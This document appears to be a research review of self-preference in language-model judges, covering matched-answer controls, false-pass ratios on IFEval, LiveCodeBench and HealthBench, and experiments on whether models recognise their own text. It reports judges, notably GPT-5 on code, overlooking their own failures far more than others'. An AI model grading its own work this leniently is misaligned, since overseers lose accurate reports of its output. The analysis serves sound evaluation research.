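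The control also helps explain why the two Chen teams seemed to disagree about model size. Larger Qwen models make fewer errors in their own favour, but a larger share of those errors depends on the answer being their own. On general instructions, Qwen2.5's confidence in its own losing answers falls from 49.8% in the 0.5B model to 22.3% in the 32B model, as larger models get better at spotting a bad answer. After subtracting the confidence each model gives to other losing answers, the difference rises from −0.2 points to 11.9. On knowledge questions, it rises from 2.8 points in the 3B model to 19.3 in the 72B model.

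The result was reversed for news summaries, which are well known as evidence of self-preference. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each judged summaries from two collections, and in all four cases they were more confident in other models' losing summaries than in their own losing ones, by 18 to 23 points. This doesn't show that they are biased against themselves. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better even though they lost. GPT-5 also supplied the reference verdicts, and if it favours other OpenAI models, a GPT-4 summary would have to be especially poor to lose.

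Roytburg and colleagues also use entropy to measure how undecided the judges were. For a two-way vote, entropy is highest at a confidence of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers were usually undecided about the substitutes too, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers take this as further evidence that uncertainty drives the votes. This evidence is weak because entropy is the same at confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, so a judge could lean towards its own answer and away from the substitute without any change in entropy.

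### Whether the substitutes are fair matches

The match only guarantees that the substitute answer lost to the same opponent as the judge's own answer, and the two may be wrong in different ways. Suppose the judge's answer is that February 2023 had 29 days and the substitute answer is 30. A judge that treats 29 as correct will be more confident in that answer, whoever wrote it, and the control will count this confidence as favouritism.

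Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so the two responses differed only in reasoning and wording. Averaged over mathematics, knowledge and code, the difference for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9. For Qwen2.5-32B it stayed near 12, and for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Accepting a particular wrong answer as correct therefore can't fully explain the difference for these three judges.

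The substitute may also come from a weaker model. When a strong judge fails a question, many of the other models that failed it will be worse at the task, and their mistakes may be easier to see. Overall, the match is good, as judges and their substitutes had similar win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. But when Roytburg and colleagues kept only the two models closest to each judge in accuracy, the evidence for self-preference weakened. Qwen2.5-72B still had a difference of 7.9 points, about twice its standard error. The differences for Qwen2.5-32B (3.9 points) and Llama-3.3-70B (2.1 points) were not distinguishable from zero. Roytburg and colleagues say that their findings hold under every matching rule, which is fair for the general drop in measured self-preference but not for the list of judges that still show it.

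Another problem is that the substitutes include models from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours the writing style of all Qwen models, it will place extra confidence in a Qwen substitute's answers, and the subtraction will remove that family preference along with the noise. Suppose the 0.35 in the example is the average of 0.38 for a Qwen substitute's wrong answers and 0.32 for an unrelated model's. Leaving out the Qwen substitute raises the difference from 0.05 to 0.08.

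Roytburg and colleagues checked this too. Excluding relatives raised the average difference as expected, but only slightly, from about 2.0 points to 2.3. The effect could be larger than average for Qwen judges, since five of the eleven models in the answer-key tests were from that family.

Independent evidence suggests such an effect is plausible. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families choose between answers by every pair of families, with no judge seeing its own outputs. A simple measure of family preference followed answer quality almost perfectly. It showed an apparent preference of 16 points for Qwen, whose answers were the best of the four families', and none for Yi, whose answers were the worst. Awuni and colleagues corrected for quality by measuring how much more support a family's answers got from their own family's judge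 than from the other three judges. After this correction, Qwen and Yi both showed a family preference of 7.6 points, while Llama had the smallest, at 3.4 points, and Gemma the largest, at 8.4.

Whether the control should include models from the judge's own family depends on the research question. Comparing the judge's answers with theirs is a strict test of whether it favours itself in particular, because these models write like the judge and have similar abilities. But if the question is whether the judge treats competitors fairly, including them makes it look fairer than it is.

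### Counting false passes

Pombal and colleagues control for a judge's mistakes in a different way, and they leave relatives out of the comparison. They look at criteria that an output objectively fails and count how often the judge marks them as met, which we can call a false pass. A high rate of false passes may only mean that the judge is lenient, so they compare the judge's rate on its own outputs with its rate on outputs from other families:

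ratio = false-pass rate for own outputs / average false-pass rate for unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook its own failures.

They tested 12 models from five families on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and judges had to predict whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests. The right answer came from running the code. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people, many of them matters of opinion. It has no answer key, so they used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference verdict.

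On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were so close to 1 that they could be chance. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from 7 false passes in 32 failures and has a margin of error from 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench most judges clearly favoured themselves, as these results from Pombal and colleagues show:

| Judge | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models' code | Ratio | Gap (points) |
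|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high partly because the model rarely passes other models' faulty code. It wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests its own code failed, but only about 2% of those that unrelated models failed. Since its code passed about 94% of the 5,685 tests, the 128 false passes would raise its score by only about 2 points. Someone using GPT-5 to rank models would barely notice this, but GPT-5 would miss more than a third of the failed tests if it were used to catch the remaining bugs in its own code.

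Ratios also make lenient judges look fairer than strict ones. Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio than Qwen3-4B but a larger gap between its two rates. A very lenient judge's ratio can't be much above 1. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio would be only 1.04 even if it passed all of its own failures.

### How much of GPT-5's ratio is difficulty

A strong programmer's bugs are usually subtle, so GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot than other models'. Pombal and colleagues confirm this concern. They measure how hard an output is to judge by the share of the 12 judges' verdicts on it that were right. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests involved outputs on which fewer than 70% of verdicts were right, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

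They then recalculated the ratio within bands of outputs of similar difficulty. If difficulty fully explained the ratio, it would drop to 1 in each band. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 where judges were right 50–60% of the time, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. At 80–90%, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. For GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same developer, the ratio was 1.1 at 50–60% and 2.0 at 60–70%, neither clearly different from 1, but it was higher in the easier bands. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8.

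A stricter comparison uses only tests that GPT-5 and one other model both failed, which holds the problem and the test constant. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3-235B's. Each comparison has only 209 to 247 tests and a wide margin of error, but even the lowest plausible ratio is about 3. This is close to the matched-answer control, except that the two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and one error may be more obvious than the other.

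Other judges' verdicts on the same code suggest that difficulty, family preference or both account for a good part of the ratio. GPT-oss-120B passed roughly 30% of GPT-5's failed tests, a higher share than it passed of its own and not far below the 38% that GPT-5 passed. Because GPT-oss-120B is related to GPT-5, its leniency could come from either cause. A panel of five judges, including GPT-5, passed GPT-5's failures by majority vote 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. The other four judges are from different families, so the panel's ratio suggests difficulty more than family preference.

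It is less clear how GPT-5 treats GPT-oss-120B in return. Pombal and colleagues report a family ratio of 11.9 for GPT-5, which implies that it passed about 22% of GPT-oss-120B's failed tests. Their direct comparison of the two models implies about 7%. Both figures are well above the 1.9% for unrelated models, but they are hard to reconcile.

### Medical answers

On HealthBench, GPT-5 overlooked 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. The ratio fell to 1.38 when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 only with unrelated models of similar quality. It rose to 1.67 when they removed GPT-oss-120B from the panel that set the reference verdicts.

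To measure the effect on a leaderboard, the researchers took each judge's score for a model, subtracted the reference score, and then subtracted the judge's average deviation across all 12 models to remove general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100. Among the other strong judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave GPT-5 a bonus of 1.9 points, Qwen3-235B took off 0.4 and GPT-oss-120B took off 2.0. All of them graded the same answers, so most of GPT-5's bonus comes from how GPT-5 judges and not from a quality that the reference panel missed.

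But both Llama judges judged their own answers more harshly than others' answers, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. A regression over all 12 judges found no general self-preference because judges that favoured their own answers and judges that did the opposite cancelled each other out. In the same regression, judges were more likely to overrate their own answers on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on most other topics. This tendency was also slightly stronger on criteria that deduct points for a fault.

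### Comparing the controls

The two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions partly because they calculate self-preference differently. One finds that most self-preference is noise, and the other finds judges that favour themselves 20 to 1. In the running example, a judge gives its own wrong answers 0.40 and other models' wrong answers 0.35. From the same result, Roytburg and colleagues would report that the control removes 87.5% of the self-preference, and Pombal and colleagues would report a ratio of 0.40 / 0.35 = 1.14.

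This conversion puts the false-pass rates in Roytburg and colleagues' terms. On IFEval, the rate for unrelated models' outputs is on average 89% of the rate for the judge's own, almost exactly the share that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench, the average is 68%, but the figure for GPT-5 is only 5%. So in both studies, most judges would make most of these errors even if the outputs were not their own. The results differ mainly because Pombal and colleagues tested newer models, a few of which are much stricter with other models' code than with their own.

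The controls also remove different effects. Roytburg and colleagues match each failed question, so a judge's confusion about that question largely cancels out, but this may also subtract some family preference. Pombal and colleagues exclude models related to the judge, but their main ratio compares failures on different questions by models of different ability, so they need the extra checks for difficulty. Awuni and colleagues' results for Qwen and Yi show how much such differences in ability can distort a comparison between author models.

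Another approach is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight current models each ranked all eight models' answers to 620 medical questions. A model's bias is the average rank the other seven judges gave its answer minus the rank it gave that answer itself. If the others rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 3, the bias is 1.2 places. All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its answers highest.

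This method rules out answer quality as an explanation for differences between judges, since every judge sees the same text, but it doesn't rule out a judge's ignorance. A model that is wrong about a drug interaction will write a wrong answer and then rank it highly because it looks right, while better-informed judges rank it lower. The matched-answer control handles ignorance better, but it can't rule out that the judge's wrong answer was more convincing than the substitute.

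Combining the two would address both problems. Suppose an unrelated judge gives the first judge's wrong answers 0.37 and the substitutes 0.32. The gap is again 0.05, so the first judge's apparent favouritism only reflects that its answers are more convincing. If the unrelated judge gives both sets 0.35, the extra 0.05 is specific to the first judge. It could still come from the first judge believing its own particular mistake, unless the substitutes make the same one.

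### Which judging format is worst

Pombal and colleagues also compared formats for judging outputs, using nine open models on IFEval. They left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of the cost. To put the formats on one scale, they counted how often a judge failed to rank an output below a better one, and compared this rate for the judge's own outputs and those of unrelated models. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with checklists or direct scoring, which were about equal. Judges that saw one criterion at a time favoured their own outputs slightly more than judges that saw the whole list.

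The errors were also milder with checklists. When judges saw one criterion at a time and overrated their own output, at least 88% of the time they scored it as equal to a better output, and they rarely scored it higher.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a small comparison of two current models, which found no self-preference when they graded with a detailed marking scheme. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Both judges therefore scored Sonnet 5's answers higher, and Luna did so by the wider margin. With only one model per family, the study can't separate self-preference from other quirks of the two judges, and it doesn't claim that the bias is absent elsewhere.

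Written criteria alone don't seem to protect a judge from bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the judges normally scored each answer on five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, before ranking it. When the researchers removed these criteria for 100 of the questions, the average bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. But in both versions the judges saw all eight answers side by side, as they would in a pairwise comparison.

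Pombal and colleagues suggest that putting a judge's output next to a competitor's makes it easier for the judge to identify and favour its own. In their data, self-preference was stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

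## Testing whether the judge recognises its own text

Recognition can explain self-preference only if judges can tell which text is theirs. A researcher must also show that recognising a text changes the judge's verdict on it. Both steps are difficult because a judge can pick out its own text without recognising it, for instance by always choosing the better of two texts if its own is usually better.

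Most research on the subject starts from the 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, who tested whether judges prefer their own outputs because they recognise them.

### GPT-4 and the news summaries

The study used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Every article came with a human-written summary, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote another. The XSum summaries were single sentences of at most 30 words, and the CNN/DailyMail ones were three or four short highlights. To remove obvious clues, the researchers deleted bullet points and openings like "Here are some highlights" and matched the punctuation to that of the human summaries.

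The judge then received an article with two summaries, one of them its own. In one prompt it had to identify the summary it had written, and in another it had to choose the one it preferred. The two prompts had almost the same layout, and both called for only "1" or "2" as the answer. The recognition score is the judge's average confidence in the right answer. It works like the self-preference score, and guessing would again produce 0.5.

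GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of the other two models and the human writers with 73.5% accuracy. The other judges did little better than a coin toss, as the average scores from Panickssery and colleagues show:

| Judge | Recognition, XSum | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Self-preference, XSum | Self-preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.747 | 0.705 | 0.912 |
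| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.481 | 0.582 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.505 |

Human summaries were the easiest for all three judges to tell from their own, and the only ones Llama 2 could tell from its own. GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its summaries from GPT-4's. GPT-4 had at least as much trouble with Llama 2's summaries as with GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-3.5 is more closely related to it.

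The interpretation of these scores depends partly on how sensitive the judges were to order. When Llama 2 had to identify its own CNN/DailyMail summaries, it changed its answer every time the two summaries in a pair swapped places. GPT-4 changed its answer in 38.3% of those pairs, was right in both orders in 59.5%, and was wrong in both in 2.2%. When GPT-4 gave the same answer in both orders, it was right about 96% of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

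Recognition got worse when the judges received one summary at a time and had to answer whether they had written it. GPT-4 rarely answered yes. Its average confidence that a summary was its own stayed below 0.2 whoever had written it, while the confidence of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed above 0.7. Only GPT-4 still usefully distinguished its own summaries from the others, with slightly higher confidence for its own.

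To check whether GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was deserved, Panickssery and colleagues collected 900 human judgements on pairs of model-written summaries. People chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage than GPT-4 gave itself. GPT-4's self-preference was strongest against human-written summaries, which the annotators did not compare with GPT-4's. When Roytburg and colleagues re-tested the summarisation data with substitute answers, they found no sign that GPT-4 especially favoured its own losing summaries.

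### Training a judge to recognise itself

Even if a judge both recognises and prefers its own text, the two may be unrelated. Panickssery and colleagues therefore changed models' ability to recognise their own text and measured the effect on their preference for it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples that each showed two summaries of one article and identified the model's own. They used up to 500 articles for training and another 500 for testing.

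"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy at recognising their own text after training on 500 articles, and that self-preference rose linearly with recognition. The effect also carried over between datasets. GPT-3.5 trained on CNN/DailyMail scored 0.764 for recognition and 0.787 for self-preference on XSum.

The results are much clearer for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2. After training on 500 articles, Llama 2's average recognition scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.79, depending on the collections used for training and testing. The evidence for the straight line therefore comes mostly from GPT-3.5.

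Fine-tuning might disturb a model's preferences whatever it teaches. As a control, the researchers also trained the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and to answer at random or always answer "1". These are some of the scores for GPT-3.5 when both training and testing used CNN/DailyMail:

| Training | Recognition | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
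| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Recognition, 500 articles | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Readability | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Length | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count | 0.176 | 0.171 |

The control models, whose training had nothing to do with authorship, show the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the other models. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis.

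The shared prompt format could also explain these results. Training GPT-3.5 to count vowels lowered both its recognition and preference scores to about 0.17, although vowel counts have no bearing on who wrote a summary or how good it is. The model may have learned a rule for answering "1 or 2" prompts with this layout and kept applying it when the question changed. If so, the models trained on recognition may have done the same. A model that has learned to pick its own summary in this kind of prompt would keep picking it when asked which summary it prefers, so both scores would rise even if recognising the text gave it no reason to prefer it.

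The causation might also run the other way. If training improved the models' writing, they might identify their summaries by their quality, and the preference would be deserved. To check this, the researchers had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals. Some fine-tuned models now wrote worse, and a few produced only the characters "1" and "2". Excluding the models that got worse, the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, and it exceeded 0.51 in only 22% of the pairings of a judge with a collection. Better writing therefore can't explain the result. However, a judge might still claim its own summary because it mistakenly thinks that summary is better, and this check doesn't rule that out.

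In the last experiment, which involved no training, Panickssery and colleagues put the name of the source in brackets after each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped. On XSum, GPT-4's self-preference was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it now favoured the other summary, which carried its name. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's dropped only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's scores hardly changed on either dataset. Author labels can evidently sway a judge, as later experiments examine in more detail, but a judge that is swayed by its own name may still be unable to recognise its text without a label.

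### What the correlation cannot prove

Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation doesn't prove that self-recognition causes self-preference. Proving this would require tools for tracing the decision inside the model, which they believed did not yet exist. More control tasks would help only up to a point. Suppose a model recognises its summaries by their wordiness. Training it to notice wordiness would raise both recognition and self-preference. But since the model recognises itself through wordiness, finding that wordiness affects self-preference would not refute the hypothesis.

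They also separate two versions of the claim. The first is that models that are better at recognising their own text favour it more. The second is that, in a single verdict, a judge prefers a summary because it recognises that summary as its own. Their experiments address the first, but for the second they have only a correlation. Before any additional training, GPT-3.5 tended to be more confident that it preferred its own summary in the pairs where it was more confident of having written it, with a rank correlation of 0.41 on XSum and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match in ranking). To test the second version, they suggest paraphrasing the text so that the judge no longer recognises it, then measuring the preference again.

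In the paper's CNN/DailyMail results, GPT-4 preferred its own summary in 87.7% of pairs whichever order the two summaries appeared in, but it identified that summary in both orders in only 59.5%. So in at least 28% of pairs, GPT-4 consistently preferred its own summary but did not consistently identify it. Either GPT-4 recognises its own text in ways that a direct question doesn't reveal, or something else causes a good part of the preference.

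### Picking the best answer instead of one's own

Summaries of 30 words leave little room for style, and three models are a small sample. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test on ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 scored below 50% and GPT-3.5 scored higher.

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. They told ten models, including GPT-4, three Claude 3 models and two Llama 3 models, to write questions whose answers would reveal whether the respondent was the same model. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Finally, each model saw a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company, and collected more than 45,000 choices from each model.

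Chance is 50% with two answers but 20% with five, so they needed a common scale. They assume that the model gives every answer a score with some random noise and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score for its own answer from one with mean X and the same spread. X is the strength of recognition, and at X = 0 the model is guessing. With two answers,

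accuracy = Φ(X / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that is right in 70% of pairs has an X of about 0.74, and the same X predicts that it will find its own answer among five about 41% of the time. For many of the models, the results with two, three and five answers did agree roughly once converted in this way.

Several models scored above chance, but the pattern of results suggests that they were choosing the answer they preferred rather than recognising their own. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5, facing Claude 3 Opus, picked its own only about 30% of the time, well below chance. Weaker models regularly claimed the stronger models' answers, and the ten models largely agreed on whose answers to claim. The order of the models whose answers were claimed most often resembled a public ranking of ability, with GPT-4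 as the main exception. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, the overall pattern stayed the same.

They found no general ability in the models to recognise their own answers, and concluded that the models were trying to choose the best answer. But they had no independent measure of answer quality, and they accept that this interpretation is a conjecture.

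Some models could also rely on verbal habits. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user, and Claude 3 Opus often declined a request before carrying it out. In one set of answers of up to about 100 words, Claude 3 Opus identified its own 82% of the time when it opened with a preamble and 62% of the time when it had neither a preamble nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 67%. Both models still beat chance without a preamble or refusal, so some of their success may have been real recognition. Most of the others showed little recognition under that condition, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet right 52% and 51% of the time.

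Davidson and colleagues also found no general self-preference, whereas Panickssery's team did. Davidson's team suggests the results may differ because the earlier study used fewer models, a single kind of task and short, tightly formatted outputs, or because the model versions were different.

### One text at a time

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, by showing them one text at a time. Each model first wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on prompts that ranged from stories to technical explanations. All ten models were then asked, for every text, whether they had written it and which of the ten had.

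Accuracy on the yes-or-no question averaged 82.1% for the shorter texts and 72.3% for the longer ones. A model that always answered no would have scored 90%, since nine texts in ten were by someone else. However, a model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own text. For example, a model that claimed half of its own 100 texts and a tenth of the other 900 would get 50 + 810 = 860 right, or 86%, even though it was five times as likely to claim its own text as another model's.

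The F1 score is fairer here because a model that always answers no scores zero. It combines how often a model is right when it labels a text as its own with the share of its own texts that it labels correctly. The imaginary model would score 0.42, but none of the ten real models reached 0.3. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never labelled a text as their own. GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of the texts, and most of those labels were wrong.

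The models did no better when asked to name the model that wrote each text. They were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Telling the models beforehand that the author was one of the ten made little difference.

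Bai and colleagues found a possible explanation in the visible reasoning of four models, which often called GPT, Claude and Gemini "top-tier" and linked good writing with those names. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name because it had no information about its own release. It also argued against claiming a text when unsure. A "no" can therefore reflect caution, outdated information or a failure to recognise the writing. The researchers add that developers may have trained some models not to identify themselves.

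Bai and colleagues infer that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, because a model must recognise its output before it can prefer it. The conclusion is reasonable if models can't recognise their own text, but the claim that recognition must come first is too strong, since a judge can favour features that are common in its own writing without knowing whose writing it is.

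A model may also hold information about authorship that doesn't reach its answer. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied three small open models as they judged whether they had written single texts. Each model's average accuracy was between 39% and 49%. The researchers then used labelled examples to find patterns in the numbers in each model's final layer, just before it answered, that were typical of its own texts and of another author's. They checked which pattern a new text matched more closely and edited the final layer to produce the corresponding answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 88% for a DeepSeek model and 66% for Llama.

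So the models' internal numbers did differ between the texts, but that alone doesn't amount to recognition. The researchers' procedure decided who the author was, using labelled examples, and the internal numbers also separated human texts from ChatGPT's, though the models had written neither. The study does show that a poor score on the yes-or-no question can't rule out that authorship, or something closely tied to it, influences a judge in other ways.

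### Why the studies disagree

The tests differ in so many ways that it is hard to say whether their results conflict. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, varied the conditions within one study. They tested 21 models from seven developers on summaries, everyday chatbot requests, sensitive questions and code, though some conditions used a subset of at least 13 models. They also compared showing a model two texts with showing it one, and pasting text into the user's message with placing it where the model's own earlier reply would be.

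| Study | Texts | Task for the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | News summaries | Pick its own from two, or say yes or no | GPT-4 clearly above chance in pairs |
| Davidson and colleagues | Answers to security questions | Pick its own from two, three or five | Models tend to claim the strongest model's answer |
| Bai and colleagues | Texts of 100 or 500 words | Say yes or no, or name the author | Near chance |
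| St. Amand and colleagues | Summaries, chat, sensitive questions, code | Pick its own from two, or say yes or no | Depends on model, task and format |

When the user's message contained a pair of texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more on every kind of text. Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell significantly below chance on several tasks. When the models judged single texts, most moved close to 50%, which is the score a model gets if it labels every text, or no text, as its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from the top three to eighth place.

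Showing the model a pair of texts gives it more to go on and lets it compare styles directly. It also makes it easy for the model to pick the better text as its own, which raises accuracy for strong models and lowers it for weak ones. That would explain the scores well below 50%, since random guessing would score about 50%.

The type of text can also affect self-recognition for accidental reasons. GPT-OSS 120B refused to answer most of the sensitive questions, so a refusal was a good clue that the text was its own. It used this clue well when shown one text at a time, but not when shown pairs.

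To measure how much models tend to claim good text as their own, St. Amand and colleagues used Elo scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of these votes. When the pair of texts appeared in the user's message, recognition accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge outranked the other model. Based on their fitted line, a typical judge picks out its own text about 60% of the time against an equally rated model, 75% against one rated 100 points lower and 45% against one rated 100 points higher.

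They also asked the models which text was better, using nearly the same wording as the recognition question. For pairs of texts, the answers accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition accuracy, depending on the type of text.

So the earlier studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models in the first study, and it judged pairs of texts. Under those conditions, a tendency to label good text as its own looks most like recognition. Bai and colleagues tested single texts, on which most models do badly.

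Some ability to recognise their own text seems to remain when the models are equally strong. At equal Elo scores, 21 of the 23 set-ups tested with pairs in the user's message had an estimated accuracy above 50%, 17 of them clearly. (Some models ran both with and without written reasoning.) The estimate was 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B and 72% for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 53% for GPT-4.1. With single texts, the highest estimate was 62%, for Claude Opus 4.1.

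Equal Elo scores mean that people like two models' answers equally, but a judge may not share their taste. If a judge overrates its own style and claims to have written whichever text it thinks is better, it will pick its own answer more than half the time against an equally rated opponent, and its self-preference will look like recognition. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for length or correctness, either of which could reveal which model wrote a text. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and current ones may do better, since stronger models tended to score higher when shown pairs of texts.

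A model can also recognise its own text without relying on style. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prefilled Claude Opus 4.1's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread". When asked about it afterwards, the model called the reply an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the internal pattern for "bread" in the model's processing of the text before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It was apparently checking the reply against its earlier internal state. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. They are also little use to a judge that reads a finished text in a new conversation, because it has no earlier state to check.

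### How perceived quality could produce both

Self-recognition and self-preference can appear linked even when judges have no ability to recognise their own text. When asked which of two texts it wrote, such a judge might pick the one it rates as better, because it has no other basis for choosing. If it rates its own text as better in 70 of 100 pairs, it will score 70% on both recognition and self-preference. A weaker judge that prefers its own text in only 40 pairs will score 40% on both. On a graph, many such judges would form a straight line, and each judge's two answers would match on every pair. The graph would look the same if recognition caused the preference.

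Davidson and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may come from the later stages of training, when a model sees many alternative answers, most of them written by models, and learns to write the kind that people rate highly. A highly rated answer then matches what the model has learned to aim for, even if the model could never have written it. Developers who use large groups of human raters will end up with similar standards, which would explain why models from different companies identify the same texts as their own.

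Perceived quality is a good explanation for why weak models claim a stronger model's work, but it explains less well a case like GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail, where the preference score was much higher than the recognition score. If GPT-4 had answered both questions by quality alone, the two scores should have been about equal.

### Training recognition and watching AlpacaEval

Some experiments avoid this problem by directly changing how well a model recognises its own text. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to identify their own text. Training on one format usually improved accuracy on others. It also made the models choose their own text more often when asked about quality, with a median increase of 25 percentage points when they compared pairs of texts.

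They then used the trained models as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. For each instruction, a judge ranked its own answer together with those of the other models. Ranking a list is further from the training task than the prompts in the 2024 study were. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its original version's answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts raised them less, by 0.14 and 0.37 places respectively. Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions, which may be noise or may mean that the small model couldn't apply what it had learned to ranking.

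Such training might only make a model better at noticing style, without authorship mattering. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. It then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen, trained to claim GPT-OSS 120B's text, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Each judge's preference shifted towards the text it had learned to call its own, so a general improvement in noticing style can't be the whole explanation.

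This is better evidence than the original correlation that recognition can affect judging, but it doesn't show that GPT-OSS ranks Qwen's text highly because it identifies the text as its own. The training rewarded GPT-OSS hundreds of times for picking Qwen's text, and that habit could carry over to the ranking task whatever the training question had been. The vowel-count results for GPT-3.5 show that this kind of spillover is a real possibility. A useful control would train a judge to pick out Qwen's text when asked which answer Qwen wrote. If it then ranked Qwen just as highly, the word "your" in the original training question would have made no difference to the ranking.

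St. Amand and colleagues also didn't compare the accuracy of the new and old rankings, so the shift they measured in self-preference may not be a shift in bias.

### Code that the judge claims as its own

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models with no special training whether they had written each output, then split each judge's own outputs by its answer. For each group, they recalculated their ratio of false passes, where 1 means no self-preference.

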